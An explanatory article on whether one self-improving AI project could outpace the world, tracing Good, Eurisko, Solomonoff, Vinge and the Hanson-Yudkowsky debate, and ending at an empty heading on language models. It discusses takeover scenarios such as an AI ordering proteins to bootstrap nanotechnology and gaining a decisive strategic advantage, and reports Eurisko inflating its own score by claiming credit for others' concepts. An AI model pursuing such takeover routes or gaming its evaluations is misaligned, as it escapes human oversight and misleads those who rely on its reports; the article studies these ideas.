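# Local AI takeoff: whether one self-improving AI project could outpace the rest of the world

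## What a local takeoff is, and how the idea arose (1965 to 2007)

A local takeoff is a hypothetical scenario in which one artificial intelligence (AI) system, or the company or country that runs it, goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it and leaves everyone else far behind. The word "takeoff" alone refers only to the rise in ability, and "local" adds that the rise happens in one place while the rest of the world does not keep up.

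Such a rise could be driven by recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps make better AI, which then helps more. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), applies the term both to laboratories where people still do almost all of the work and to those where AI does all of it. If the process compresses years of AI progress into months or less, the result is an intelligence explosion. Some writers use that phrase more loosely, including Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who apply it to any chain of events that leads "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole.

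### Speed and locality

A takeoff can be fast or slow, and either kind can be local or global. It is fast and local if one company's system begins redesigning itself in March and by April nothing else on Earth compares with it. Debaters call a local takeoff that takes weeks or less "foom". A takeoff is fast and global if half a dozen frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models of their day) buy the same chips, read the same papers and hire one another's staff, and all take off within the same spring. A slow, local takeoff might involve a country that controls the supply of advanced chips and pulls ahead over fifteen years, with no dramatic change in any single year. In a slow, global takeoff, AI spreads over decades, as electric motors did, and every industrial country ends up with much the same machines.

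Arguments for foom often give evidence only that AI will improve quickly. This doesn't show that one project will be ahead of all the others, because the others may be improving quickly too.

It also matters whether a program, a company or a country is supposed to pull ahead. A program that rewrites its own code could outpace the company that owns it once the staff can no longer follow what it does. A company could outpace its competitors, then lose its lead when two of its engineers join one of them. A country could outpace other countries while several firms inside it stay about level with each other. The gap between two American companies is therefore weak evidence about the gap between America and China.

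The leader can be ahead in different ways. It may have better AI than its rivals. It may produce more than the surrounding economy, which is much harder, because a firm with far better AI than anyone else can still account for a tiny share of world output. Or it may have power over others, up to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other superiority sufficient for complete world domination.

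### What has to hold

For one project to get from a working self-improvement loop to dominance over everybody else, several things have to be true together.

1. The loop has to beat diminishing returns. Ideas get harder to find as a field matures, and each round of improvement must add enough research ability to make up for that. The usual measure is the returns to research effort, written r: the number of times research output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Above 1, automated research speeds itself up.
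2. The project that gets the loop going needs a head start longer than its rivals need to catch up and start loops of their own.
3. There must be little diffusion, meaning the spread of methods and technology from the leader to others by publication, sale, imitation, staff moves or theft.
4. The leader needs a way to turn AI into resources outside the laboratory, such as money, chips, factories and energy.
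5. Nobody interrupts. Rivals and governments have to fail to stop the project, or choose not to.

A lead in AI alone requires the strong self-improvement loop, the head start, the slow diffusion and enough time without interference. A lead over the economy also requires the outside resources. These conditions conflict with one another. A company can protect its methods by keeping its best system secret so that rivals can't study it, but it then gives up the income from selling access, which could buy more chips.

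How much a head start matters depends on how fast capability grows. Suppose a follower reaches every level of capability exactly six months after the leader. If capability doubles every d months, the follower is at 2^(−6/d) of the leader's level. That is one half if capability doubles every six months, 1/64 if it doubles every month, and about 1/67,000,000 if it doubles every week, which gives 26 doublings in half a year. The follower is six months behind in every case, but a lead that hardly matters in ordinary times could become enormous if progress accelerated. Ord lists this widening gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind among the dangers of recursive self-improvement, since it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

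The calculation assumes that the lead, measured in time, stays constant, which it may well not do. It may grow if the leader's AI does the research and covers in one month what will take the follower six, or shrink if the follower copies the leader's methods and skips the dead ends. The calculation also needs a scale on which "half the level" means something. Such a scale is reasonable for the amount of work a given stock of computing hardware can do, but much less clear for intelligence. Finally, if the leader reaches a ceiling, the follower draws level six months later, however large the ratio once was, so the leader has only those six months to gain something lasting from its advantage.

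### Good's argument

The idea of a self-improving machine predates these distinctions. Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, returned to it repeatedly. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described a route. People would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a human baby. For a small percentage more, they could build "the baby Newton and better". They would then educate the machine, including in how it was itself built, and set it to work on a successor that was bigger and much cheaper for its size. By "explosive" he meant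 progress far faster than any science had ever seen. He guessed the date would be 1978.

The version that people quote is from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. The argument is short, and Ord reprints it. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than people can, and could produce a successor more capable than itself. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that machines would soon far exceed human intelligence. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us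 how to keep it under control. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) includes this proviso when it quotes Good.

Good's argument does not justify the word "unquestionably". A machine might be able to design a better one, but only slightly better, or only after a long time. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, the total improvement stays limited however many generations follow. Good needs the improvements to compound, and he gives no reason why they should. A smaller gap is that his machine surpasses any one person, whereas better computers are built by thousands of engineers working together. A machine that is better than each of them individually may still be slower than all of them combined.

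Good's 1965 argument does not address whether a takeoff would be local. He writes of "the first" ultraintelligent machine but never asks how soon a second would follow. He had considered that question in a 1962 essay, and his answer was nearly the opposite of a local takeoff. He supposed that America and Russia would build the first two machines, which would meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and presumably decide to connect themselves into one. The single machine would thus result from a merger, without either project outpacing the other. He thought it desirable that there should sooner or later be a single machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He also remarked that with tight enough communication, it would be a matter of definition whether there was one machine or several.

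### Eurisko, a program that revised its own rules

Good had left open whether a program could improve its own ability to make improvements. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, tried and failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods (Solomonoff, 1985, *The time scale of artificial intelligence*). Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, made more progress.

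Lenat's first attempt was AM, the Automated Mathematician. It started with 115 concepts in set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next, and from these it reached arithmetic and the prime numbers. After about 200 discoveries, it found little more of value. Johnson (1984), who interviewed Lenat, reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that the share of AM's new concepts that were worthwhile fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat concluded that rules written for sets worked poorly for numbers, and that AM needed a way to produce new rules. Eurisko, which he conceived in 1976, was meant to do this. It stored heuristics in the same form as the concepts they worked on, so that a heuristic could examine, alter or combine other heuristics. Each entry had a worth score from 0 to 1000, which rose or fell with its results.

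Eurisko's fame comes from a war game, the Trillion Credit Squadron competition of the game Traveller. Each player designs a fleet of futuristic warships on a budget of a trillion credits, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat, who had never played it, typed in 146 concepts from the rules by hand and gave the program a starting fleet of about twenty big, well-armed ships, much like those most entrants would bring (Lenat 1983, *EURISKO*). Eurisko then varied the design, simulated a battle between two fleets, compared the winner with the loser, and turned the difference into a new design rule that constrained the next round of variations. The whole process took 1,300 hours of computing.

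Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons instead of one huge gun. In a typical battle, the enemy's twenty ships sank about fifteen of Eurisko's in the first exchange and lost five. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and the enemy had one. Eurisko won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, but it won again in 1982 with a fleet of fast, unarmoured ships, because some of its more general rules still applied, such as choosing a design that was nearly, but not quite, extreme. Lenat was looking forward to the 1983 tournament when he wrote his paper, but he later told Johnson that the organisers had threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time. He did not enter.

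Less of Eurisko's success came from self-improvement than the legend suggests. Every morning Lenat went through the night's output, threw out heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He credited himself with about 60% of the 1981 win and the program with 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. He also acknowledged that Eurisko had found loopholes with little bearing on real naval design. For example, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crewmen and put 101 aboard. The first hit then made no difference, leaving 100. A similar though less extreme fleet took second place that year, so somebody else had come close to the same answer.

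There is little evidence that Eurisko improved itself. When Lenat applied AM's methods to heuristics, small random changes to their code almost always produced rules that were useless or worse. Such changes had worked in mathematics because AM's programming language, Lisp, happened to suit the subject. Altering a short piece of Lisp that defines a mathematical idea often produces another mathematical idea, but this was not true of heuristics. Probably the most important improvement in the whole project came from Lenat rather than the program. He designed a new language for heuristics that split each rule into dozens of small labelled parts, so that a change to one part usually left something meaningful.

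Even then the yield was small. In 500 hours on elementary mathematics, Eurisko considered about a thousand new concepts. Two hundred proved interesting, and eleven of those were valuable new heuristics, though none was both powerful and specific to the field. Lenat had also let the program alter its own control code, the part that decides what to do next, and reported that this "has always resulted in bugs". Testing a new heuristic took about ten times the effort of testing an ordinary concept, because one might have to create and test a dozen concepts to judge it.

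The scoring could also be exploited. Johnson describes a heuristic whose worth kept rising during one run because it only looked for the most highly rated new concepts and entered its own name as their creator. Each new subject also needed a new set of concepts and starting rules typed in by hand. In an account of the program on the Alignment Forum, Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg say this limit is why Lenat moved on to his next project, Cyc, an attempt to write down common-sense knowledge for computers.

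Good had no actual example of a self-improving program to support his argument. Eurisko was one, and its gains did not compound. But it was a single program running on the hardware of its day, so its failure does not show that later systems must stall in the same way.

### From Solomonoff's equations to the seed AI

Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of machine learning, wrote in 1985 that Lenat had not been able to get Eurisko "to devise good heuristics for itself", and he listed a machine that could usefully work on its own improvement as a milestone still to come. He put the feedback into equations. He also closed the smaller of the two gaps in Good's argument by distinguishing a machine with the problem-solving capacity of one human from a machine with the capacity of the whole computer science community. He allowed about ten years between them, enough time to build ten thousand copies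 of the first machine as hardware got cheaper.

Solomonoff writes c for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with 1 as its starting size. R is the rate of spending on AI computers, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Then

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

In words, spending adds artificial researchers, more of them as computing gets cheaper, and computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. He set A to 0.1733 so that a community of constant size would double the computing power per dollar every four years, about the pace of his day. Together the two equations give

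dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because growth depends on the square of c, once c is large a community of twice the size grows about four times as fast, and c reaches infinity at a finite date. Solomonoff calculates that this takes 4.6 years for R = 1, which means spending enough to match the whole human community within a year at starting prices. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5 years. His worked example starts in 2025, when ten thousand machines with the power of a human brain should cost 100 million dollars. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on leads to the "infinity point" about 11 years later.

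He did not believe in the infinity. He said such results usually mean that the equations have broken down, and that his forecast depended on computing costs continuing to fall. Only past performance and "faith" supported that assumption. He still thought hundredfold growth in those 11 years very likely. Ord points out that recent economic models of AI research use the same feedback loop, in which AI labour speeds up the progress that makes AI labour cheaper.

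A local takeoff cannot happen in Solomonoff's model. The variable c counts everybody, and x is what a dollar buys for any customer, so each gain reaches everyone at once. In an afterthought, however, he observes that two scientists who communicate well are far more productive than two who work apart, and that the parts of one large machine would communicate better than any group of people. If so, a single large system should outperform the same computing power divided among many owners, which is a reason to expect concentration, though he does not draw that conclusion.

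Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the idea its popular name, the Singularity, meaning the point at which superhuman intelligence takes over driving progress. His 1993 essay lists four ways to reach it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human mind. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge is bolder than Solomonoff about speed. He thinks change might come "in the blink of an eye", because minds that run simulations faster than ours should outpace us as we outpace natural selection. This analogy leaves open whether each further improvement would be harder than the last. He allows that the runaway might never start, for instance if the brain turned out to have vastly more computing power than people thought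 and hardware progress levelled off before matching it.

Vinge does not argue that one project would pull ahead, and much of what he says suggests otherwise. A takeoff in which an entire network wakes up would be far from local. He observes that new ideas used to take decades to sink into the culture, but took about eighteen months by the time he was writing. He expects bans to fail because the competitive advantage is so great that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first", which assumes that someone else is close behind. He also says in passing that in the world of his day "losers take on the winners' tricks", which treats diffusion as a normal part of economic life.

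Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who had co-founded an institute devoted to the subject, described a takeoff that is local because of how the AI is designed. He used the term "seed AI" for a program that people build only until it can take over its own improvement. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, credit his writings of 2001 and 2007 with the strict sense of recursive self-improvement, in which a system gets better at improving, not just at its tasks. A chess program that tunes its evaluation of positions gets better at chess but not at tuning. Eurisko's fleet designs do not meet this standard, though its eleven mathematical heuristics just about do. Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly met it.

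Unlike the gains in Solomonoff's community, a seed AI's gains are changes to one program's code, so a rival can't benefit from them without obtaining the code or finding the same changes independently. They also don't require a new chip factory, which was the slowest part of Solomonoff's loop. These differences lead naturally to the idea of a local takeoff. But a local takeoff would follow only if one program, working on itself, could improve faster than all the world's other researchers and programs combined, and if what it learned stayed inside the project. The concept of a seed AI assumes both. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson asked Yudkowsky to defend these assumptions.

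## 2008 to 2011: Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether one project could pull ahead

Hanson, who teaches at George Mason University, began the debate in November 2008 with a question about a business plan. For several weeks, he and Yudkowsky answered each other's posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. They argued again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the whole exchange.

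Yudkowsky claimed that AI would at some point make a local and fast jump, taking weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The AI would end up far more intelligent than anything else, and would soon produce technology that would take people decades to develop. He thought this would probably include molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. The AI could start by ordering custom proteins over the Internet from laboratories that deliver within 72 hours.

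Yudkowsky noted that most critics objected to the idea that takeoff would be fast, but Hanson objected to the idea that it would be local. Hanson expected AI to come from a world economy of specialised producers who buy from one another, copy one another and grow together. They agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. But Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded system would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky put the chance at over 10%.

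### The UberTool plan

Hanson described the business plan of an imaginary company called UberTool. Many tools help people make other tools, sometimes in a loop where A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. If the loop is short and each link is strong, all the tools can improve quickly together. UberTool believes it has found such a set of tools. It plans to spend millions on improving them, keep nearly all the improvements to itself, and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It will reveal itself only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

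Hanson was doubtful because such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He thought no more than three in human history had been large and lasting enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson also gave a real example, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and he then led a skilled team that pursued the idea for years. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world, but he seemed to have everything UberTool would need: the most powerful invention of the century, an accurate idea of what people would do with it, and a plan to use the tools to improve the tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s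 and the team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of a modern computer would have helped them much, because good tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of makers and users.

Yudkowsky replied that a computer mouse "isn't recursive enough", because it doesn't design a better mouse. He argued that Engelbart's computers made his team perhaps 10% better at inventing, that people still did most of the work on the next tool, and that much of what they learned was hard to keep from others. He wrote that it would have been different if each mouse click had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point. Hanson found 10% implausibly low for the difference between modern office tools and those of 1950. Yudkowsky answered that most office work doesn't count, because only improvements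 used to make further improvements can compound.

### Cascades, insight, recursion and cycles

Yudkowsky therefore needed to explain why an AI's improvements would compound when Engelbart's did not. He thought of progress as a search through an enormous space of possible designs. The speed of the search depends on how many better designs are close to the current one, what resources the searcher has, and how efficiently it uses them. He gave several reasons why an AI's progress might suddenly speed up.

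One is the cascade, in which one improvement makes a different one possible. Farming, for example, sped up history without anyone having to work harder at inventing. Farmers stayed in one place and traded repeatedly, which led to records of debts and then to writing. Surplus food also supported cities, where specialists could spend their lives on one subject.

Another is insight, by which Yudkowsky meant a piece of knowledge that makes a whole class of problems easier to solve. Before calculus, for example, each problem about motion needed its own trick. Natural selection works mostly through small changes to existing designs, while a person with the right insight can go almost directly to the answer. Yudkowsky thought that Eurisko had stalled because it lacked this kind of insight.

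Yudkowsky put most weight on recursion. Suppose an AI stores its memories with algorithm X, and someone asks it to write a better one. It solves this like any other programming problem and installs the result in itself, so it brings a better mind to the next problem. People have never improved themselves this way. Science and writing changed what they know and how they work, but did not redesign their brains.

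Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a bond. If the owner spends the interest each year, the total received grows in a straight line, y = mt. If the owner reinvests it, growth depends on what has already accumulated:

dy/dt = my

and y then grows exponentially. He didn't think that anyone could describe a real AI with such an equation. But he argued that if human progress was already exponential or faster with an unchanging brain, then feeding the results back into the brain should produce something much more extreme. Either the AI is too weak to improve itself and stalls, or it takes off. A gradual takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

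Yudkowsky's own example shows a gap in this reasoning. A bond that pays 3% a year, with all interest reinvested, doubles in about 23 years, so its growth neither stalls nor explodes. Whether a self-improving AI would grow like the bond or much faster depends on numbers that he said he could not supply.

### Fermi's reactor

Yudkowsky used a nuclear chain reaction to illustrate cycles, in which the output of a process becomes its next input. On 2 December 1942, at the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi's team finished the 57th layer of a pile of graphite and uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one split atom that go on to split another. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and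 57th layers.

For most of the day, Fermi's team pulled out the last control rod a little at a time. Each time, the radiation rose and then levelled off, as Fermi had predicted. At 3:25 in the afternoon he ordered the rod out another twelve inches, and this time the radiation kept rising. With k at 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes, and Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes.

The physics of uranium is the same whether k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, is 0.9994 or 1.0006. But at 0.9994 a single split atom leads to about 1,700 in total before the chain dies out, while at 1.0006 the chain can keep growing until something else stops it. Yudkowsky thought that self-improvement might have a similar threshold. He illustrated the case below it with an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. If the compiler speeds itself up by 20%,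 it can use the time saved to find further improvements, but these add only 4% and the next round adds 0.8%, so the total never exceeds 25%.

The reactor is good evidence that a steady process can have a sharp threshold, but weaker evidence about speed. When k is 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,155 generations, which took two minutes in Fermi's pile. If each generation were a round of software improvements that took a week, doubling would take 22 years. A takeoff in weeks needs either a k well above 1 or very short rounds. Yudkowsky expected short rounds because an AI would think at the speed of transistors, though fast thinking helps less if each round has to wait for a long experiment. He also called the analogy inexact. The same reaction happens over and over in uranium, but an AI can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so k could fall as the easy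 improvements run out.

The comparison is least helpful on locality, because a neutron that escapes from the pile is lost, while an idea that escapes from a laboratory can lead to further ideas in another. A local takeoff needs k above 1 inside a single project. Suppose that each improvement in AI leads to 1.2 further improvements across the industry, of which only 0.3 occur in the laboratory that made the first one. The industry as a whole would then take off, but no laboratory could do so alone. Hanson expected something close to this.

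### From apes to humans

Yudkowsky's other main example was the human brain. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, and by his figures the two species still share 95% of their genetic material. The human brain is three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex, the front part, which does much of our planning, is six times as large. These differences are modest, yet only humans can build spacecraft. Evolution also did not slow down as it approached the human design. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky argued that if a blind process could improve brains this far without visible diminishing returns, an AI that understood its own design should do better.

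He made the same point in a dialogue set before human history, in which a sceptic finds it absurd that one species could pull ahead. The sceptic argues that chimpanzees have nearly the same genes as the new hominids, so they should be about 95% as good at trading ideas. He adds that the hominids will trade with the chimpanzees even if the chimpanzees are worse at everything. The dialogue was a joke about Hanson, since the sceptic reasons like an economist and is wrong.

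Hanson replied that genes rarely cross from one species to another. Once the ancestors of humans had evolved a better brain, chimpanzees had no way to copy it, and it could spread only as humans spread. But human inventions also spread by imitation and conversation, which has limited how far the first people to have an invention could get ahead. Hanson asked what would keep an AI's improvements from spreading in the same way.

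Yudkowsky thought the answer was obvious because the improvements would be changes to the AI's own mind, and no human could install a better algorithm in their cortex. But this only shows that humans would fall behind AI. Hanson was asking about a world with several AIs, and he complained that he had been waiting for Yudkowsky to argue that very point.

In 2011 Yudkowsky returned to the comparison between humans and other animals. He said that other animals had been around for millions of years longer, yet humans outcompeted them completely because the architecture of the human brain let people develop knowledge of all sorts. A species without that architecture could not really compete. Hanson questioned whether the better brain explained so much of this success. He said that humans probably had language a million years ago and have since become vastly more powerful by accumulating culture.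 He argued that if someone improved the brains of a group of humans and left them in a forest, cut off from everyone else, the rest of us would still outcompete them.

Hanson and Yudkowsky can both be right about the past, because a better brain may have made culture possible. For AI, the important factor is how long it takes to accumulate knowledge. Early humans had to discover almost everything over many generations, while an AI could read what people have already written. That makes a fast takeoff more plausible, but it gives less reason to expect a local one, because rival AIs could read the same material.

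### A new growth mode, but for the whole world

Hanson based his own forecast on economic history. He argued that long-run growth had been steady except for rare transitions, when a faster mode of growth appeared with little warning. He counted perhaps four: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Farming made growth about a hundred times faster, and he thought the changes brought by humans, farming and industry were similar in size.

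A world economy that grows by 4% a year doubles in about 18 years. Multiplying by a hundred for each earlier transition gives doubling times of very roughly 1,800 years for farmers and 180,000 years for foragers. Hanson predicted that the transition to the next mode would take a few years at most, and that the economy would then double every week to every month. He thought the transition might already be due, but put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

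This would be a very fast takeoff by ordinary standards, but Hanson expected it to be worldwide because the winners' advantage had shrunk from one great innovation to the next. The form of life that exists today seems to have eliminated every trace of any others. The first farmers and the first industrial nations did well, but other people copied them. Hanson attributed the shrinking advantage mainly to information leaking more easily, partly because people shared more standards.

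Hanson listed about fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap tends to be wide if past wins help produce future ones, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to be narrow if competitors can learn what the others are doing, share standards, own shares in each other or need each other's products. Yudkowsky accepted every factor and added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes something it can use to compete better. He said he focused mostly on this factor.

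Yudkowsky did not accept Hanson's forecast. He argued that every data point in Hanson's history of human growth came from human brains running at the same speed, and he saw no reason for the pattern to continue once minds a million times faster replaced them. Hanson responded by testing Yudkowsky's theory against the same history. If changes in how thinking works, such as writing and science, caused the great accelerations, they should explain farming and industry. But Hanson argued that few early farmers could write, and that what they wrote did little for farming. Scientific thinking had also appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Yudkowsky replied that he was trying to measure the pace of discovery, not production, and that his theory was only good for rough, qualitative predictions.

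Neither Yudkowsky's history nor Hanson's is a strong basis for a forecast. Yudkowsky's is too loose to check. Hanson's includes only a handful of transitions, and he expects the next one to be shared mainly because of two of them, farming and industry.

### Could one project do without everyone else?

Hanson thought that people who imagine a local takeoff underestimate how much progress in each part of the world depends on progress in all the others. He had made this argument in a 1999 essay about autarky, or self-sufficiency, which he reposted during the debate. He argued that a project could take over the world by itself only if its field needed almost nothing from outside and advances in that field alone were enough to overpower everyone else.

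In 2010 Hanson parodied the argument for local takeoff by applying it to cities. The land around New York City was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002 by one estimate, mainly because so many people want to be near each other. In the parody, someone who discovered a deep theory of cities could in principle design a better one, collect trillions from the people who moved in, spend the money on better theories and finally conquer the world. Hanson argued that nobody worries about this because a good city depends on getting many details right, and no single theory covers them all. He thought that minds were similar, with too many interdependent parts for anyone to redesign them all at once.

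Yudkowsky answered that specialisation is not always worth the trouble. An ordinary computer does its hard calculations on its own processors instead of sending them to specialists around the world, even though sending information costs almost nothing. He also gave an example in which a one-day lead would be enough. In it, advanced nanotechnology already exists, and a state gets human-like researchers running on computer chips one day before anyone else. Within an hour the researchers have upgraded themselves to run a hundred thousand times faster than a human, and within another hour a million times faster. One day at that speed is about 2,700 years of thinking.

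The example depends on the nanotechnology, which lets the researchers rebuild their own hardware without waiting for factories. Hanson attacked the same assumption in Yudkowsky's main scenario, in which an AI orders proteins by mail. He remarked that taking over the world might require more than a few proteins. Yudkowsky answered that ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, already work as fairly general factories and can reproduce themselves. Hanson replied that this assumed extreme intelligence, because a week-old machine that nobody had noticed would have to know enough to turn those proteins into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world. Yudkowsky did not show that the steps from ribosomes to such an industry would be quick.

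Hanson did accept that one late discovery could produce a large lead if the hardware for exploiting it was already in place. He expected the first machine minds to be emulations, detailed copies of human brains running on computers. Their arrival would go fairly smoothly if researchers could already scan and model brains well and were only waiting for cheaper computers. But if computers were already cheap and one group suddenly found the last missing piece of the model, that group could gain enormous wealth. If it also believed it was in a total war, it might turn that wealth into an overwhelming military advantage. Yudkowsky had described much the same danger as a "resource overhang", a large stock of resources that becomes available all at once.

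Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely one project was to pull ahead. Yudkowsky thought progress toward AI would include sudden jumps, so that even after years of open cooperation, one more discovery could give its owner the option of taking over the world. He contrasted AI with technologies that develop too smoothly for anyone to win outright, and with those that let one party pull ahead only if the parties stop sharing what they know. Hanson warned that any large technology can start to look like a way to take over the world if people expect their rivals to treat it as a war. He wanted a reason to think AI was different that did not depend on that expectation.

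### Sharing what an AI has learned

Even if an AI project needs little from outside, its lead will shrink if others can use its results. In their debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky made claims about this that later events could test. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review on the forum LessWrong from about fifteen years later, collects many of these claims.

Yudkowsky pointed out that AI researchers in 2008 used many incompatible designs, so nobody could buy a standard package of learned knowledge and plug it into a new system. He thought sharing knowledge would be hard even between two AIs with the same design. If both saw an apple for the first time, each would form its own concept of it and build other concepts on top, until they were in effect thinking in different languages. An AI could easily alter its own code, but selling the alteration to an AI with different code would be just as hard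 as sharing knowledge.

Hanson thought the variety was a sign that AI was still a young technology. New technologies usually start in many forms, such as steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes, and then settle on one that later seems obvious. Commercial developers also have reasons to follow standards. He expected AI designs to converge and sharing to get easier as the technology matured.

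### A few insights or a mass of detail

Most of these arguments rested on a disagreement about what intelligence is made of. If intelligence depends on a few general insights, one team could find them all and keep them secret, but no team could build it alone if it depends on a huge amount of detailed knowledge.

Yudkowsky held the first view strongly enough to plan around it. His small organisation, then called the Singularity Institute, hoped to build a self-improving AI itself. At the 2011 debate, held at the trading firm Jane Street, the debaters pictured a takeoff as "a brain in a box in a basement". Yudkowsky guessed that AI was then about ten insights away from being superhuman, and that perhaps only one or two of these were really important.

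Hanson had said in 2008 that a few insights help almost everywhere, while a great many help only a little. After the 2011 debate he wrote that powerful insights about architecture are quite rare, and that successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough to apply old methods on a larger scale. His example was Watson, the IBM program that had just beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and he credited its win mainly to combining many small contributions.

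The two disagreed most sharply over Cyc, Lenat's hand-coded store of common-sense knowledge. Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that AI learned slowly because it knew so little, and Hanson found this plausible. Yudkowsky called almost all of Cyc's knowledge fake. He said that if someone replaced its English words with random strings of letters, nothing would connect it to the real world. Hanson objected that doing the same to a person would ruin their ability to hold a conversation. By 2011 he had conceded that Cyc might have too little information, or have it in the wrong format.

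Whether AI progress depends on a few insights or a mass of detail is weaker evidence about whether a takeoff would be local than Hanson and Yudkowsky assumed. An insight that fits on one page is easy to keep secret, but it is also easy to steal, and a rival who hears of it can catch up quickly. A vast body of detail is hard for one company to build, but it may also be hard for rivals to copy. Few insights therefore favour a local takeoff only if they stay secret for long enough, and a mass of detail counts against one only if it is spread among many owners.

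### Scoring the predictions

The reviewer on LessWrong searched the 700-page volume for predictions about events before superhuman AI, and asked who would have been more surprised by the years that followed, a reader who believed Hanson or one who believed Yudkowsky.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or brain emulations? | AI | Emulations, more likely than not | Yudkowsky, by a little |
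| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one AI help others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter far more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge humans have accumulated? | Little, with the right architecture | A great deal | Too unclear to call |

The reviewer gave Hanson a slight advantage overall, but acknowledged that other weightings could produce anything from a draw to a clear win for Hanson.

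The verdict on computing power has the best support. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, though he said he had no real numbers behind the guess. Researchers usually date the rise of deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, to AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. Its methods already existed, but its makers used graphics chips to train a much larger network. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* estimated that the computing power used in a single large training run grew more than 10,000-fold between 2012 and 2020, while better algorithms reduced the amount needed for a given result by a factor of 44. Others thought the factor of 44 was too high, because it came from one narrow task.

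One commenter raised a good objection, arguing that researchers in 2008 would have benefited more from receiving the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, than from a shipment of modern chips. The reviewer admitted to probably preferring the paper too. The history of the field shows that algorithms achieved little without large amounts of hardware, but this doesn't mean that hardware achieves much without the algorithms.

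Several readers disputed the verdict on sharing. The reviewer pointed out that developers routinely reuse trained networks for new tasks, and can merge two versions of an image generator by averaging the numbers that make up each network. Critics replied that averaging works only for networks that share a starting point and early training, and that companies usually train each new large language model from scratch. They thought Yudkowsky was right that two separately trained AIs can't simply exchange what they have learned. Other readers noted that a weaker model can learn a good deal by training on a stronger model's answers, as hobbyists were already doing.

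Hanson has a better case on improvements, since a better version of the transformer helps with speech, images and text in any laboratory that learns of it. But people made these improvements and often published them. One reader suggested that Yudkowsky had meant the changes an AI would make to what it had learned, not to a general design that everyone uses, and there was little evidence about changes of that kind.

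### Large language models

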